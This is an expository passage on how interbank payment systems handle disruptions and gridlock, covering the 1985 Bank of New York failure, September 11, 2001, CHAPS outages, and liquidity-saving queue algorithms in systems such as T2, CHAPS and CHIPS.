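In 1985, Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government securities for the large Wall Street brokers. It received securities from sellers and passed them on to buyers. Both transfers went over Fedwire, which exchanges securities for money in a single step. When securities arrived, the Federal Reserve took the price out of the bank's account and paid the seller. The money returned to the account only when the bank delivered the securities to the buyer, so the bank was overdrawn for part of any normal day.

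*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) traces the problem to a flaw in the bank's new software, which made it fail at 32,000 transactions. On Wednesday, November 20, the bank handled a record number of transfers, and the software failure damaged its database of accounts and transactions. On Thursday, securities kept arriving and the bank kept paying for them, but it couldn't deliver them to the buyers and collect payment.

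The New York Fed, the branch of the Federal Reserve that dealt with the bank, was slow to learn of this. Early on Thursday, the bank sent what looked like a routine message that it was still finishing Wednesday's work. The New York Fed heard of a software problem at about 11:30 a.m. and learned only in the afternoon that it was blocking deliveries. The overdraft had passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. The New York Fed kept Fedwire open until 2:15 a.m. so that the bank could deliver what it could and borrow elsewhere. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, about one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank's account was still overdrawn by $1 billion after the loan because the bank had miscalculated its position.

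The loan came from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for lending to banks. The New York Fed held the undelivered securities and the bank's own assets as collateral, so it ran little risk of loss. Sellers got their money on time. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that refusing to pay them would have left other firms short of cash and forced other banks to overdraw their own accounts (Volcker, 1985, *Statement by Paul A. Volcker*).

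This happened on a small scale on Friday. By 11 a.m. the bank had overdrawn its account by another $2 billion, and the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for the account for about an hour and a half. According to the New York Fed's president, other firms then became less willing and less able to transfer securities among themselves. The bank repaired its system later that day and repaid the loan.

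The rescue raised a question about incentives because the bank paid 7.5% interest on the loan, less than the market rate. Volcker testified that the bank had gained nothing overall, because it had to finance some $25 billion of securities that earned it no interest. But he called this outcome fortuitous and suggested a penalty rate for such cases. The Federal Reserve Board's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* followed in May 1986.

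Ennis and Price explain that if everyone expects the central bank to lend, clearing banks and their customers have less reason to pay for backup sites and testing. They also doubt that the case for stepping in is as strong as it looks, because everyone in a payment system has contracts with the others and can bargain over reliability. That argument is more convincing for a clearing bank's own customers than for a bank two or three steps down the chain, which may never have dealt with the one that failed.

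### September 11, 2001

Fedwire ran without interruption on September 11, but many banks had trouble reaching it. *Payment System Disruptions and the Federal Reserve Following September 11, 2001* (Lacker, 2003) describes the damage. A collapsing building sent steel beams into a telephone exchange that controlled more than 40% of lower Manhattan's lines. Bank of New York evacuated its headquarters and its main operations center, which stood a block from the World Trade Center. It worked from backup sites with unreliable connections for the rest of the week. The bank normally handled 140,000 transfers a day worth $900 billion, according to Bank Systems & Technology. At one point that week, it was reportedly behind on $100 billion in payments.

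This time the bank, like Bank B in the three-bank example, could receive money but had trouble sending it. A handful of other New York banks had the same problem. Money piled up in their accounts, and the rest of the system ran short. But Lacker shows that balances rose noticeably at about 800 of the 8,500 institutions with accounts at the Federal Reserve, far too many for direct damage to explain.

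The table gives McAndrews and Potter's figures. The last column is their estimate of how strongly banks' payments responded to the payments they received.

| Date | Number of payments | Value ($ billions) | Opening balances ($ billions) | Response to receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 10 | 436,312 | 1,591 | 13 | 0.765 (normal days) |
| September 11 | 249,472 | 1,216 | 13 | 0.229 |
| September 12 | 332,433 | 1,696 | 44 | 0.358 |
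| September 13 | 376,937 | 1,952 | 104 | 0.199 |
| September 14 | 423,256 | 2,009 | 121 | 0.599 |
| September 17 | 462,522 | 2,312 | 111 | 1.190 |

The number of payments fell by 43% in a day and their value by 24%. The value was back to normal on September 12, but the banks needed far more money to send those payments. Turnover fell from above 100 to below 20 by September 14.

Timing explains much of the banks' extra need for liquidity. On September 11, banks sent more than a third of the day's value after Fedwire's usual closing time of 6:30 p.m. They normally bunch their payments between 3:30 and 5:30 p.m., and in each of those hours they offset payments worth about 20% of the day's total. Over the four days from September 11, that share fell to between 5% and 10%. McAndrews and Potter calculate that a drop of 10 percentage points during those two hours could raise the banks' need for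 liquidity by $163 billion, about eleven times their usual balances.

### Measuring the banks' responses

To see whether banks had become slower to pass money on, McAndrews and Potter estimated how a bank's payments in each minute depended on its receipts over the previous 15 minutes. They pooled data on 20 large banks, which accounted for more than 60% of Fedwire's volume, and compared the days after the attacks with 107 normal days. In simplified form, their equation is

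payments = *a* + *b* × receipts + other influences + error.

Here *a* is a bank's willingness to pay regardless of how much it receives, and *b* is the response shown in the table. The other influences include the bank's opening balance, its net receipts earlier in the day and the time of day. The method also allows for lasting differences between banks.

A bank often sends no payments in a given minute, so McAndrews and Potter used a Tobit model, in which one equation predicts both whether a bank pays and how much. As a result, *b* is not simply the share of each dollar that a bank passes on, and its changes from day to day are more informative than its level.

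Chance can't explain the fall in the response from 0.765 to 0.229, because the standard error for each day after the attacks was about 0.05 or less. Controlling for each half-hour of the afternoon, when payments usually peak, lowered all the estimates but didn't change the pattern. The response was then 0.632 on normal days, 0.083 on September 13 and 0.863 on September 17.

Plentiful money can't explain all the changes in how strongly banks' payments responded to receipts. A bank with plenty of money can pay without waiting for receipts, so a weak response doesn't necessarily mean that it is hoarding. This could explain a weak response on September 13, when banks opened with eight times their usual balances. But the response had already collapsed on September 11, when balances were still normal, and it was strongest on September 17, when balances were again more than eight times normal.

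McAndrews and Potter offer two explanations for the collapse. One is that as incoming payments became irregular, banks stopped counting on them and held on to more of their own money. Such caution would explain why payments were still disordered on Friday, September 14, after engineers had largely restored communications, and why balances stayed high for several more days. Banks also rushed for liquidity in Europe on September 12, although the attacks had damaged nothing there.

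The other explanation is that broken communications made it harder for even willing banks to pay. If a customer has reached its credit limit, for example, its bank may call other banks to ask whether money is on its way to that customer. Credit officers must also approve the payment before the payments staff can release it. With telephones down and staff scattered, all this took longer, so banks were slower to pass on the money they received. Both explanations imply a lower *b*, so the estimates can't distinguish between them.

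### The Federal Reserve's measures

At 9:44 on the morning of September 11, the Federal Reserve told banks over Fedwire that the system was fully operational and would stay open until it could close in an orderly way. At 11:25 it said the discount window was available, and around noon it told the public the same. For the next three days its staff called banks often, urging them to send payments and to consider borrowing if they ran short. It also kept Fedwire open late every night that week, closing at 11:30 p.m. on Wednesday.

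The money came through several channels. The table uses Lacker's figures, in billions of dollars.

| Source of money | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount window loans | 37 | 46 | 8 | almost none |
| Overnight overdrafts | 2 | 4 | under 0.5 | almost none |
| New overnight loans to securities dealers | 0 | 38 | 70 | 81 |
| Early credit for checks | 4 | 23 | 47 | 44 |

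The last row was partly a side effect of grounded aircraft. When a bank deposits checks, the Federal Reserve credits it on a fixed schedule and collects from the paying bank once the checks arrive. With no planes to carry the checks, the Fed collected late but chose to keep crediting on time.

It also agreed to supply dollars to the central banks of the euro area, Britain and Canada, because some foreign banks had trouble getting collateral to their American branches. Collateral can be the slowest part of an emergency loan, according to Federal Reserve History's *Just Another Wednesday* (2026), so the authorities now encourage banks to pledge it in advance.

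On Friday, the Federal Reserve waived its fees for daytime overdrafts, backdated to Tuesday. On Monday, September 17, it cut its target for overnight interest rates from 3.5% to 3% and promised to keep supplying unusually large amounts of money until markets were working more normally.

The change from discount window loans to dealer loans affected which banks received the money first. All the main dealers held their accounts at Bank of New York or J.P. Morgan Chase, so a loan to a dealer first raised the balance of one of those banks. The money then had to reach other banks through payments or the interbank lending market, both of which were working badly. A discount window loan goes directly to the bank that asks for it. McAndrews and Potter calculate that discount window loans made balances 8% less concentrated on September 11 and 9% less concentrated on September 12 than they would otherwise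 have been.

Much of this lending followed from rules already in place. By Wednesday night, banks held $95 billion more than on Monday. Dealer loans, check credit and dollars for foreign central banks had added $66 billion, while cash withdrawals and other factors had drained $20 billion. Discount window loans and overnight overdrafts supplied the remaining $50 billion or so. Lacker calls this result virtually preordained. Most banks could overdraw during the day, and an overdraft that a bank can't cover by closing time becomes some form of overnight credit. To prevent this lending, the Federal Reserve would have had to shut the discount window and start rejecting payments.

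### Why early payment may not resume by itself

If caution was part of the problem, repairs alone might not have ended it. *Illiquidity in the Interbank Payment System following Wide-Scale Disruptions* (Bech and Garratt, 2006) shows why by extending the two-bank game to many banks. Each bank owes every other bank $1, and the fee *F* and the delay cost *D* work as before. A disaster forces some banks to pay late. Once those banks recover, all banks are free to choose when to pay.

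Let *θ* be the share of banks paying late. In a large system, a bank that pays early is overdrawn by roughly that share of its payments, so paying early costs it about *θF* per dollar. Waiting costs *D*. The bank therefore pays early only if

*θ* < *D*/*F*.

With the 5-cent fee and 2-cent delay cost used earlier, the threshold is 40% of the banks. If the disaster hits fewer, banks soon go back to paying early. If it hits more, each bank does better to wait, even after every computer is working again, and the slowdown spreads to banks that were never damaged.

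Bech and Garratt prove this with a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever any one bank changes its timing to its own advantage. For *n* banks it is approximately

*P*(*θ*) = *n*²(½*Fθ*² − *Dθ*).

Its lowest point is at *θ* = *D*/*F*, and it rises toward early payment on one side and late payment on the other. Whether the banks end up paying early or late depends on which side of that point the disaster leaves them.

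Whether a large bank pays on time can determine whether smaller banks return to early payment. Suppose one bank receives 20% of every smaller bank's payments, with the same costs as before. The smaller banks return to early payment if fewer than half of them are late while the large bank pays on time, but only if fewer than a quarter are late while it cannot send payments.

If 30% of the smaller banks are late, the outcome depends on how soon the large bank recovers. While it cannot send payments, paying early costs a smaller bank (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) × 5 = 2.2 cents, slightly more than waiting, so more and more banks hold back. If the large bank recovers while fewer than 40% of the smaller banks are late, it pays early and the others follow. Otherwise, it waits too.

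The model suggests two remedies. The central bank can cut the fee below the cost of delay until payments are flowing again. It can also call the banks and ask them to pay early, but calls, like any other assurance, can work only in a stag hunt.

### Repair, money or telephone calls?

In 2001, the repairs, the money and the calls came within a few days of one another. Repairs were necessary because money could not restore lost payment records or connect a bank to its customers. The number of payments rose each day from September 12 to 17 as engineers restored the links, but balances were also far above normal throughout.

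Overnight interest rates held steady that week, which is the clearest sign that the money helped. Without the money, Lacker argues, banks short of funds would have bid rates up and perhaps sold other assets to raise cash. The money probably also explains why the value of payments recovered on September 12, while the response to receipts was still weak. Banks could pay with borrowed funds instead of waiting for incoming payments.

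The calls are hardest to judge. The staff made them from Tuesday to Thursday, and the response to receipts was lowest on Thursday. The calls may have done little or kept things from getting worse. The response rose to 0.599 on Friday, but on the same day Bank of New York announced that nearly all its systems were running, the Federal Reserve announced the fee waiver, and opening balances peaked. McAndrews and Potter think the Federal Reserve's actions were probably effective, but they call the exact effect "difficult to resolve".

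By September 21, opening balances were back to $13 billion. The fee waiver ended that day, and payments remained orderly. Bech and Garratt's model predicts that early payment can continue after such support is withdrawn. But payments would also have remained orderly if broken equipment had been the only problem.

### Earlier crises

Payments between US banks had broken down before 2001. Lacker compares 2001 with several of these episodes and concludes that the initial shocks differed but spread in similar ways. In the banking panics between 1863 and 1914, New York banks refused to ship currency to banks elsewhere in the country, which then held back their own payments to New York. In the panics of 1893 and 1907, according to a historian Lacker cites, the large New York banks had enough reserves in total, but the reserves were not at the banks that needed them. In 1873, the city's banks had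 pooled their reserves and were able to keep paying.

In 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt mid-morning New York time. Some banks had already paid it German marks and never received the dollars it owed in return. New York banks then refused to pay for currency trades until they confirmed that the other side had paid. To get payments moving, New York's private payment system let senders recall a payment until 10 a.m. the next day. This made senders more willing to pay, but receivers could no longer count on keeping the money.

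In those cases, banks feared that others were insolvent. In 1985 and 2001, the trouble was technical and the banks were sound, which made emergency lending much easier. The public also did not rush to withdraw cash in 2001, and its holdings rose by only $1.6 billion from Monday to Wednesday. If the same damage had struck a weak banking system, the Federal Reserve would have had to decide quickly which banks deserved credit, and each refusal would have blocked more payments. Lacker counts at least four disruptions of this kind in thirty years, about as many as there were recessions.

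### How healthy banks treat a stricken one

When one bank cannot send payments, others can protect themselves by not paying it. In the three-bank example, A could have kept its $50 if it had known that B was unable to send. Merrouche and Schanz (2008), in *Banks' Intraday Liquidity Management during Operational Outages*, looked for this behavior in CHAPS, Britain's RTGS system. They studied eight outages in 2007, each at one of the five largest banks and lasting between 16 minutes and almost two and a half hours. For each outage, they measured how long the affected bank took to receive another £1 billion and compared this with the time it took on the most recent working day when no bank had an outage.

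During an outage, that time rose by about 60% on average. The increase peaked at about 100% some 40 minutes into the outage, then shrank. It was about 150% in the morning and 20% in the afternoon. Differences in outage length explain part of this gap. Without the two longest and two shortest outages, the increase was 48% in the morning and 21% in the afternoon.

Merrouche and Schanz explain the difference with a game in which urgent payment orders may arrive later in the day. In the morning, a bank doesn't know whether it will need its money for urgent orders, so it avoids sending money to a bank that can't send any back. By the afternoon, it knows what it has to pay, and waiting only raises the risk of missing the deadline.

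Payments between healthy banks hardly slowed. The time to receive £1 billion rose by 5.7%, which was not statistically significant, but the standard error was 12.4 percentage points, so a slowdown of as much as 30% would also fit the data. Still, the result is very different from what happened in New York in 2001. Perlin and Schanz estimate that British banks also send more just after money comes in, but they had more liquidity relative to their payments. In 2006, five of them settled £5 to £10 of payments for each pound of liquidity they had at the start of the day, according to the *Summary of Working Paper no. 370*. The American figure in August 2001 was about $34 per dollar, even counting overdrafts as liquidity.

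It probably also mattered how much banks knew about each other's problems. A CHAPS bank must report a technical problem within 15 minutes of identifying it, so the others can soon hold back payments to that bank and keep paying everyone else. In September 2001, several banks were in trouble at once and many telephones weren't working. A bank that couldn't tell who was able to pay had reason to be cautious about paying anyone, and such caution spreads the shortage.

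A cyberattack could create the same uncertainty. One attack has already impaired some banks' access to Fedwire. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* discusses work by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee on what an attack on one of the network's top five banks could do. Unlike a software fault, an attack can be timed. The British results suggest that the afternoon would be the worst time, because healthy banks then keep paying a bank that can't pay them back. Most of the money on Fedwire also moves in the afternoon.

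An attack may also be harder to recognize than an ordinary breakdown. In 1995, a hacker broke into Citibank's transfer system and moved at least $10 million to accounts at other banks. Lacker points out that a bank under attack might shut down its own payments to limit its losses. Other banks would then have to decide whether to keep paying it, perhaps before the attacked bank knew which of its records to trust.

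## How does a central queue settle payments that no bank can make alone?

When a bank's computers fail, only repairs or new money can make up for the payments it isn't sending. A gridlock is easier to end, because the banks involved already have enough money to settle some of their payments together. They lack a central coordinator that can see all the waiting payments and settle a group of them at the same time. A central bank can do this if banks send their payments to a central queue instead of holding them in their own computers. Such a queue is called a liquidity-saving mechanism if it holds payments until incoming or offsetting payments can fund them.

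In a ring of three payments, anyone can see which ones to settle together. A real queue may contain hundreds, and the central bank has to work out which of them can be settled together.

### Choosing the largest group

The central bank looks for the largest group *X* of queued payments that can settle without leaving any bank below its limit:

maximize *V*(*X*), subject to *B<sub>i</sub>* − *S<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) + *R<sub>i</sub>*(*X*) ≥ 0 for every bank *i*.

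As before, *B<sub>i</sub>* is the bank's balance, and *S<sub>i</sub>* and *R<sub>i</sub>* are the amounts it would send and receive. *V* is either the total value or the number of payments in the group.

The problem has two versions. In the bank clearing problem, which Güntzer, Jungnickel and Leclerc (1998) studied in *Efficient algorithms for the clearing of interbank payments*, the central bank may choose any payments to settle. In the gridlock resolution problem, which comes from Bech and Soramäki, it must also settle each bank's payments in the order that bank wants.

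The bank clearing problem is NP-complete, so every known method that always finds the best group of payments to settle can become impractically slow as the queue grows. Suppose Bank A has $100 and owes $60, $50 and $50 to three banks that owe nothing to anyone. If the central bank settles the largest payment first, the remaining $40 covers neither of the others, whereas settling the two $50 payments would use the whole $100. The central bank can try every combination of three payments, but 30 payments have more than a billion combinations, and each further payment doubles the number. In a real queue, what each bank can afford also depends on which of the other banks' payments the central bank settles.

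*An optimization algorithm for the clearing of interbank payments* (2006) shows that the problem is also non-approximable, which means roughly that no fast method can guarantee a result within a fixed percentage of the best one. The paper proposes a fast rule of thumb that did well in experiments but has no guarantee.

### Why a fixed order makes the problem easy

If a bank has ten payments in a fixed order, the central bank has only eleven options for it: settle none of them, the first, the first two, and so on. That alone doesn't make the problem easy. Twenty banks with ten payments each still allow 11<sup>20</sup> combinations, which is more than a hundred billion billion. But with a fixed order, the central bank can find the best combination by removing payments one at a time, without ever having to reconsider. Bech and Soramäki's algorithm does this in three steps:

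1. Put every queued payment in the group.
2. Calculate the balance each bank would have if the whole group settled.
3. If some bank would be below its limit, remove the last of its payments that is still in the group and return to step 2. If no bank would be, settle the group.

Removing a payment leaves the sender with more money and the receiver with less, so the receiver may fall below its own limit and have one of its outgoing payments removed too. The process always ends quickly, because each round permanently removes one payment. A queue of 200 payments therefore takes at most 200 rounds.

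This procedure never removes a payment that could have settled. Let *Y* be any group of payments that could settle in the required order, and suppose the current group still contains all of *Y*. If Bank *j* is in deficit, it still receives at least as much in the current group as it would in *Y*, so it could afford to send its payments in *Y* alone. It must therefore be sending at least one payment outside *Y*. Because the group follows the bank's own order, these extra payments come last, so removing *j*'s last payment leaves *Y* intact.

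The same reasoning applies in every round, so the algorithm never removes any payment in a group that could settle. When it stops, the remaining group contains every other group that could have settled. Only one group can contain all the others, so the result doesn't depend on which deficit bank the algorithm deals with first. This group also has both the highest total value and the most payments, so the central bank never has to choose between the two.

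The argument fails without a fixed order. In the $100 example, either the $60 payment or the two $50 payments could settle, but not all three, so the central bank would have to favor some receivers over others. Bech and Soramäki consider this a practical objection to approximate methods, since at least one bank would have done better under the true best solution.

### A worked example

Suppose Bank A has a balance of 1, and Banks B and C have nothing. A has queued a payment of 5 to B, followed by one of 4 to C. B has queued 5 to C, and C has queued 5 to A. No bank can make its first payment.

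| Step | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include all four payments | 1 − 9 + 5 = −3 | 0 − 5 + 5 = 0 | 0 − 5 + 9 = 4 |
| Drop A's last payment (4 to C) | 1 − 5 + 5 = 1 | 0 − 5 + 5 = 0 | 0 − 5 + 5 = 0 |

Removing one payment leaves no bank in deficit, so the central bank settles the other three, worth 15 in total. A then has a balance of 1 and still owes C 4. That payment is now deadlocked until A gets another 3.

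Two banks would be in deficit if B also had a payment of 2 to A at the end of its queue. With every payment included, A would finish at −1 and B at −2. The algorithm can drop A's and B's last payments in either order, and the same three payments of 5 settle.

The result depends heavily, however, on the order of payments within a bank's queue. If A had queued the 4 to C before the 5 to B in the original four-payment example, A would again be 3 short, but the algorithm would drop the 5 to B. B could then no longer pay C, so the algorithm would drop B's payment too. That would leave C 1 short, so the algorithm would also drop C's payment to A, and without that money A couldn't pay the 4 to C. Nothing would settle, although the banks would have the same money and owe the same amounts as before. A central bank that could skip A's first payment would still settle the 15.

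### When the central bank can skip payments

Methods for the bank clearing problem use that freedom, but their results are uncertain. *Liquidity Saving Mechanisms and Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Xing, 2023) describes the best of five methods that Güntzer and colleagues proposed. This method also starts with every payment and picks the bank with the largest deficit, but it tries to do as little damage as possible. It first restores any removed payments to that bank that their senders can now afford. If the bank is still short, the method removes payments whose receivers can do without the money. It removes payments that other banks need only if that fails. At each step it prefers the smallest payment that covers the deficit. At the end, it restores any payments that have become affordable.

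In the reversed example, this method drops A's payment of 4 to C, because it is the smallest that covers the deficit of 3, and settles the other 15.

Xing also ran Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, on the bank clearing problem and compared it with both algorithms on artificial queues. Gurobi tended to do better than either and could report how far its answer might be from the best possible one. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so an exact method may still be practical for many real queues. But a central bank can't stop settling payments while a program works on an unusually difficult queue.

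### How much delay does the algorithm remove?

Bech and Soramäki tested their algorithm on payments from 64 days in Denmark and 100 days in Finland. They simulated each day without the algorithm and then with it, at six levels of liquidity ranging from the minimum needed to settle every payment by the end of the day to enough to settle every payment immediately. Their measure of delay is 0 if every payment settles immediately and 1 if every payment waits until the end of the day.

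| | Denmark | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 13 |
| Average payments per day | 925 | 1,428 |
| Time in gridlock at minimum liquidity, without the algorithm | 62% | 15% |
| Reduction in delay when liquidity was low | up to 50% | about 10% |
| Gridlocks the algorithm could clear completely at minimum liquidity | 11% | 20% |

Queues formed well before liquidity reached the minimum. Cutting liquidity by a fifth from its highest level produced queues for 82% of the day in Denmark and 66% in Finland. Many of these queues were deadlocks because only a few payments were waiting, which left little to offset. Gridlocks became more common as liquidity fell further and more payments queued.

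In most gridlocks, the algorithm could settle only part of the queue. The remaining payments were then deadlocked, as in the worked example, so the system spent more of the day in deadlock with the algorithm than without it. Those payments could not have settled anyway, which shows the limits of better coordination. At the lowest liquidity level, the algorithm increased the time the Danish system had no queue by only about half an hour a day.

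As liquidity fell, delays grew longer on average and varied more from day to day. The algorithm helped most on the worst Danish days, when it sharply reduced delays, so it may be valuable even in a system that seldom needs it.

Finland gained less because its system was connected to the rest of the euro area. Payments from abroad made up about 32% of turnover and never queued in the simulation. They brought in money however little the Finnish banks held, so there were fewer gridlocks to resolve. Because they never queued, they also couldn't be used to offset queued Finnish payments to other countries.

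Like the liquidity estimates from the same data, these results assume that banks don't change their behavior, and Bech and Soramäki warn that the simulations may therefore exaggerate the queues. The Danish system had no central queue, so banks there had already held back some payments in their own computers. A bank that knows an algorithm will find offsetting payments might also hold less money, which would reduce the benefit.

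According to *Simulating interbank payment and securities settlement mechanisms with the BoF-PSS2 simulator* (Leinonen and Soramäki, 2003), another limitation of simulations is that they can compare only designs somebody has thought of, so they can't rule out a better one.

### Queues in use

Denmark's central bank built the algorithm into KRONOS, the payment system it launched in November 2001. In 2025, Denmark moved settlement of its central bank money to the infrastructure of the euro area's central banks, according to the Federal Reserve.

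The euro area's RTGS system, T2, checks for offsetting payments as soon as a new payment arrives. If Bank A sends a payment to Bank B, T2 checks whether a queued payment from B to A could settle at the same time. It checks the top of B's queue first, then searches further down for payments that would leave B with more money. If the new payment still can't settle, it joins A's queue, which T2 keeps trying to clear with other algorithms, according to the European Central Bank's *Business Description Document*.

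T2 relaxes the order rule for most purposes. The ECB's *T2-T2S Consolidation User Requirements* (2026) distinguish urgent, high-priority and normal payments. Urgent and high-priority payments generally wait their turn, but a normal payment can overtake an earlier normal payment from the same bank. If both of A's payments in the reversed example were normal, the 5 to B would not have to wait for the 4 to C. Banks can still keep some control by reserving money for urgent payments and by limiting how much more they send to another bank in normal payments than they receive from it.

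Britain's CHAPS payment system searches for offsetting payments at intervals. The Bank of England's *How has the Liquidity Saving Mechanism reduced banks' intraday liquidity costs* (2014) describes the mechanism, which began in April 2013. For two minutes, CHAPS settles urgent payments one by one while the others collect in a queue. It then pauses for about 20 seconds while an algorithm looks for payments that offset each other between pairs of banks or around rings of three or more. The matched payments settle at the same instant, and the rest wait for the next cycle. A bank can cap the net amount it pays out in any one cycle.

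Each matched payment still settles individually and in full. This is legally different from netting, but the banks need no more money than netting would require, according to the Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism User Guide*. The banks get most of the benefit of netting without its credit risk.

The Bank of England measured the savings by adding up how far each bank's payments ran ahead of its receipts at the worst point of the day. Before the change, this total averaged £21.2 billion. Between July and November 2013 it averaged £16.9 billion, compared with about £21.2 billion in a statistical model of what would have happened without the mechanism, a saving of about £4 billion, or 20%. Over the next four months, the total averaged £18.7 billion, compared with a modelled £22.5 billion, a saving of 17%. The model used only about half a year of earlier data, so the estimated savings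 could include the effects of other changes after April 2013. Still, they are close to the estimates the Bank of England cites for similar mechanisms in Japan (15%) and South Korea (20%).

Simulations before the launch had suggested that CHAPS could save about 30%. The Bank of England thinks the gap comes partly from the simulations' assumptions about how banks would manage their payments. The number of banks settling in CHAPS had also risen from 17 at the time of the simulations to 21 by 2014, which may have left a smaller share of payments that offset each other.

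Banks also began submitting payments earlier. The share of the day's value submitted by eight in the morning rose from about 8% before the mechanism to about 24% afterward. This fits Bech's game, in which offsetting removes the cost of paying early if the other bank does the same. Payments then waited in the queue for about seven and a half minutes on average, but the time by which half the day's value had settled barely changed, from 12:11 to 12:00, so the banks saved money without slowing payments down. For six months after the launch, the Bank of England met with the banks to discuss which payments to queue and for how long, and it credits these meetings with much of the saving.

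Such savings matter less when money is plentiful. Seaward (2016), in *Saving Liquidity in a Liquidity-abundant World*, notes that British banks had built up so much money at the central bank that they had little reason to use the mechanism well. Some of the payments that used the most liquidity also had to be made at fixed times, so the banks couldn't hold them until an offsetting payment arrived.

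### CHIPS

CHIPS, a private American system for large dollar payments, normally settles payments by netting them. The Clearing House, which operates CHIPS, explains the design in *The Strategic Role of the CHIPS® Network in Modern Liquidity Management*. Banks set money aside for CHIPS, and an algorithm queues their payments and nets them among many banks throughout the day. A bank that needs a payment settled sooner can raise the payment's priority or put in more money.

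In 2025, CHIPS settled an average of $2.014 trillion a day, with $26 of payments for each dollar of funding, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026). The ratio was 26 in 2023 and 29 in 2024 (The Clearing House, 2025). It fell back to 26 in 2025 because banks chose to set aside a larger buffer in uncertain times, so the ratio depends on how cautious the banks are as well as how good the algorithm is.

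The Clearing House also estimates that settling $2 trillion of payments takes about $96 billion of funding in CHIPS and would take $442 billion in an ordinary RTGS system. That is a saving of 78%, far more than in CHAPS. But $2 trillion divided by $96 billion is about 21, not 26, so the company must have calculated the two figures differently. The $442 billion is also its own estimate of what its customers would need elsewhere. The Bank of England's comparison was stricter because it used the amounts banks had actually needed when they were already timing payments to reduce their funding.

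### Changing the order instead

A central queue can also reduce the money banks need by reordering payments that settle one at a time. Suppose A owes B $10, B owes C $10, and all three accounts are empty. If B pays first, A and B each have to find $10. If A pays first, B can use that money to pay C, so only A has to find $10. Offsetting can sometimes reduce the amount further. If C also owed A $10, the three payments could settle together with no money at all, but settling them one at a time would still require one bank to put up the first $10.

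McMahon, McGillivray and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Efficiency of Payments Systems Using Quantum Computing*, tested reordering for the Bank of Canada. They collected payments in batches of 70 and searched for the order that needed the least additional money. For each bank *i*, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the most it has been overdrawn so far that day, and *N<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) its position after *t* payments of the new batch. The task is to choose the order that minimizes the sum of the extra amounts *b<sub>i</sub>*, subject to

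*b<sub>i</sub>* + *m<sub>i</sub>* + *N<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≥ 0 for every bank *i* and every *t*.

There are about 10<sup>100</sup> ways to order 70 payments, so nobody can check them all. McMahon and colleagues used a hybrid service from D-Wave, a maker of quantum annealers, that combines an annealer with ordinary computers. A quantum annealer represents a problem as a physical system whose lowest-energy states correspond to the best solutions. An annealer with 5,000 quantum bits was too small to handle this problem alone.

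The data came from 30 days between 2015 and 2017 in LVTS, the Canadian system that Lynx has since replaced. Reordering saved C$240 million a day on average, and each bank's share of the savings was roughly proportional to its payments. The wait was about 90 seconds per batch, nearly all of it spent collecting 70 payments.

The average overstates the saving on a typical day, because three of the 30 days account for almost half of the total. The median saving was C$129 million, and on one day the banks needed C$21 million more than they would have without reordering. This can happen because the program handles each batch without knowing what will come next. Even the average saving is only between 1% and 2% of the C$15 billion to C$20 billion that Canadian banks set aside each day for large payments in 2021, though the two figures come from different years and systems.

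Only about a quarter of the 9,717 batches offered any savings. In about half, no bank went further into debt than it already had that day, so there was nothing to save. In the rest, the original order was already the best one, or a bank had a large payment to make and nothing coming in to fund it. Increasing the batch size to 140 payments raised the saving from C$33 million to C$360 million on one test day and from C$97 million to C$192 million on another, but lengthened the wait to about three minutes. With more than 300 payments per batch, the program found orders worse than the original unless it had hours to run.

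The test doesn't show that the problem needs a quantum computer. McMahon and colleagues compared D-Wave's service with one free conventional program, which usually took more than two hours on a batch of 70 payments and sometimes failed after a day. They didn't try a commercial program like the one Xing used, or a rule of thumb. D-Wave also doesn't disclose how its hybrid service divides the work, so the ordinary computers may have done most of the work.

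## How do banks respond to rules meant to prevent delay?

A central queue can settle only the payments that banks send to it, and a bank may still prefer to hold payments back. Payment systems therefore also have rules that make late payment more costly or early payment less risky. Each rule changes a different part of a bank's decision about when to pay, and banks have sometimes responded in ways the designers did not intend.

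### Quotas and late fees

CHAPS banks long had targets of sending half of their daily payment value by noon and three quarters by 2:30 p.m., averaged over a month. Lynx, the Canadian system that opened in 2021, has similar targets of 25% of the day's value by 10 a.m., 60% by 1 p.m. and 80% by 4:30 p.m., according to *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity* (Garratt, Lu and Tian, 2023).

A quota with a penalty raises the cost of delay. In the two-bank fee game, when lateness carries a 2-cent penalty, the confidence a bank needs before it pays early falls from 60% to 20%. In the collateral game, the penalty has no effect unless it exceeds the 3 cents a bank saves by waiting. A quota also makes each bank more confident that money will arrive, because each bank knows the others face the same deadline.

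But a bank can meet a quota on value by sending a few large payments in the morning and holding back the rest. If the quota is averaged over a month, the bank can also fall behind on a bad day, when the others most need its money. In CHAPS, half of the day's value had settled by about noon, close to the quota's deadline, both before and after the queue was introduced in 2013. This is consistent with the quota working, but it doesn't show what the banks would have done without one.

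Swiss Interbank Clearing, the Swiss RTGS system, used prices instead. It charged the sender more for payments that entered the system or settled late in the day. A fee per payment mainly affects small payments. If holding $100 million until the afternoon saves a bank $500, an extra charge of a few dollars won't persuade it to pay sooner. Late fees also do little when a bank has no money to pay with. The Swiss fees already rose during the day in the 1990s, but banks moved many more payments to the morning only after the central bank began lending to them in 1999.

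### Limits on one counterparty

A bank can also limit how much more it sends to another bank than it has received from that bank. This reduces what the other bank can gain by waiting. Suppose banks A and B each owe the other $50 million in five payments of $10 million, and A sets a limit of $10 million. After A's first payment, B must send $10 million before it receives any more. The two banks can then make all ten payments with $10 million between them. Without the limit, B could collect the whole $50 million before sending anything.

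If B's computers fail, the limit also caps how much of A's money is stuck at B. It does automatically what healthy British banks did during the outages of 2007. But it also blocks payments to a sound bank that is only waiting for incoming payments, so tight limits can spread a delay.

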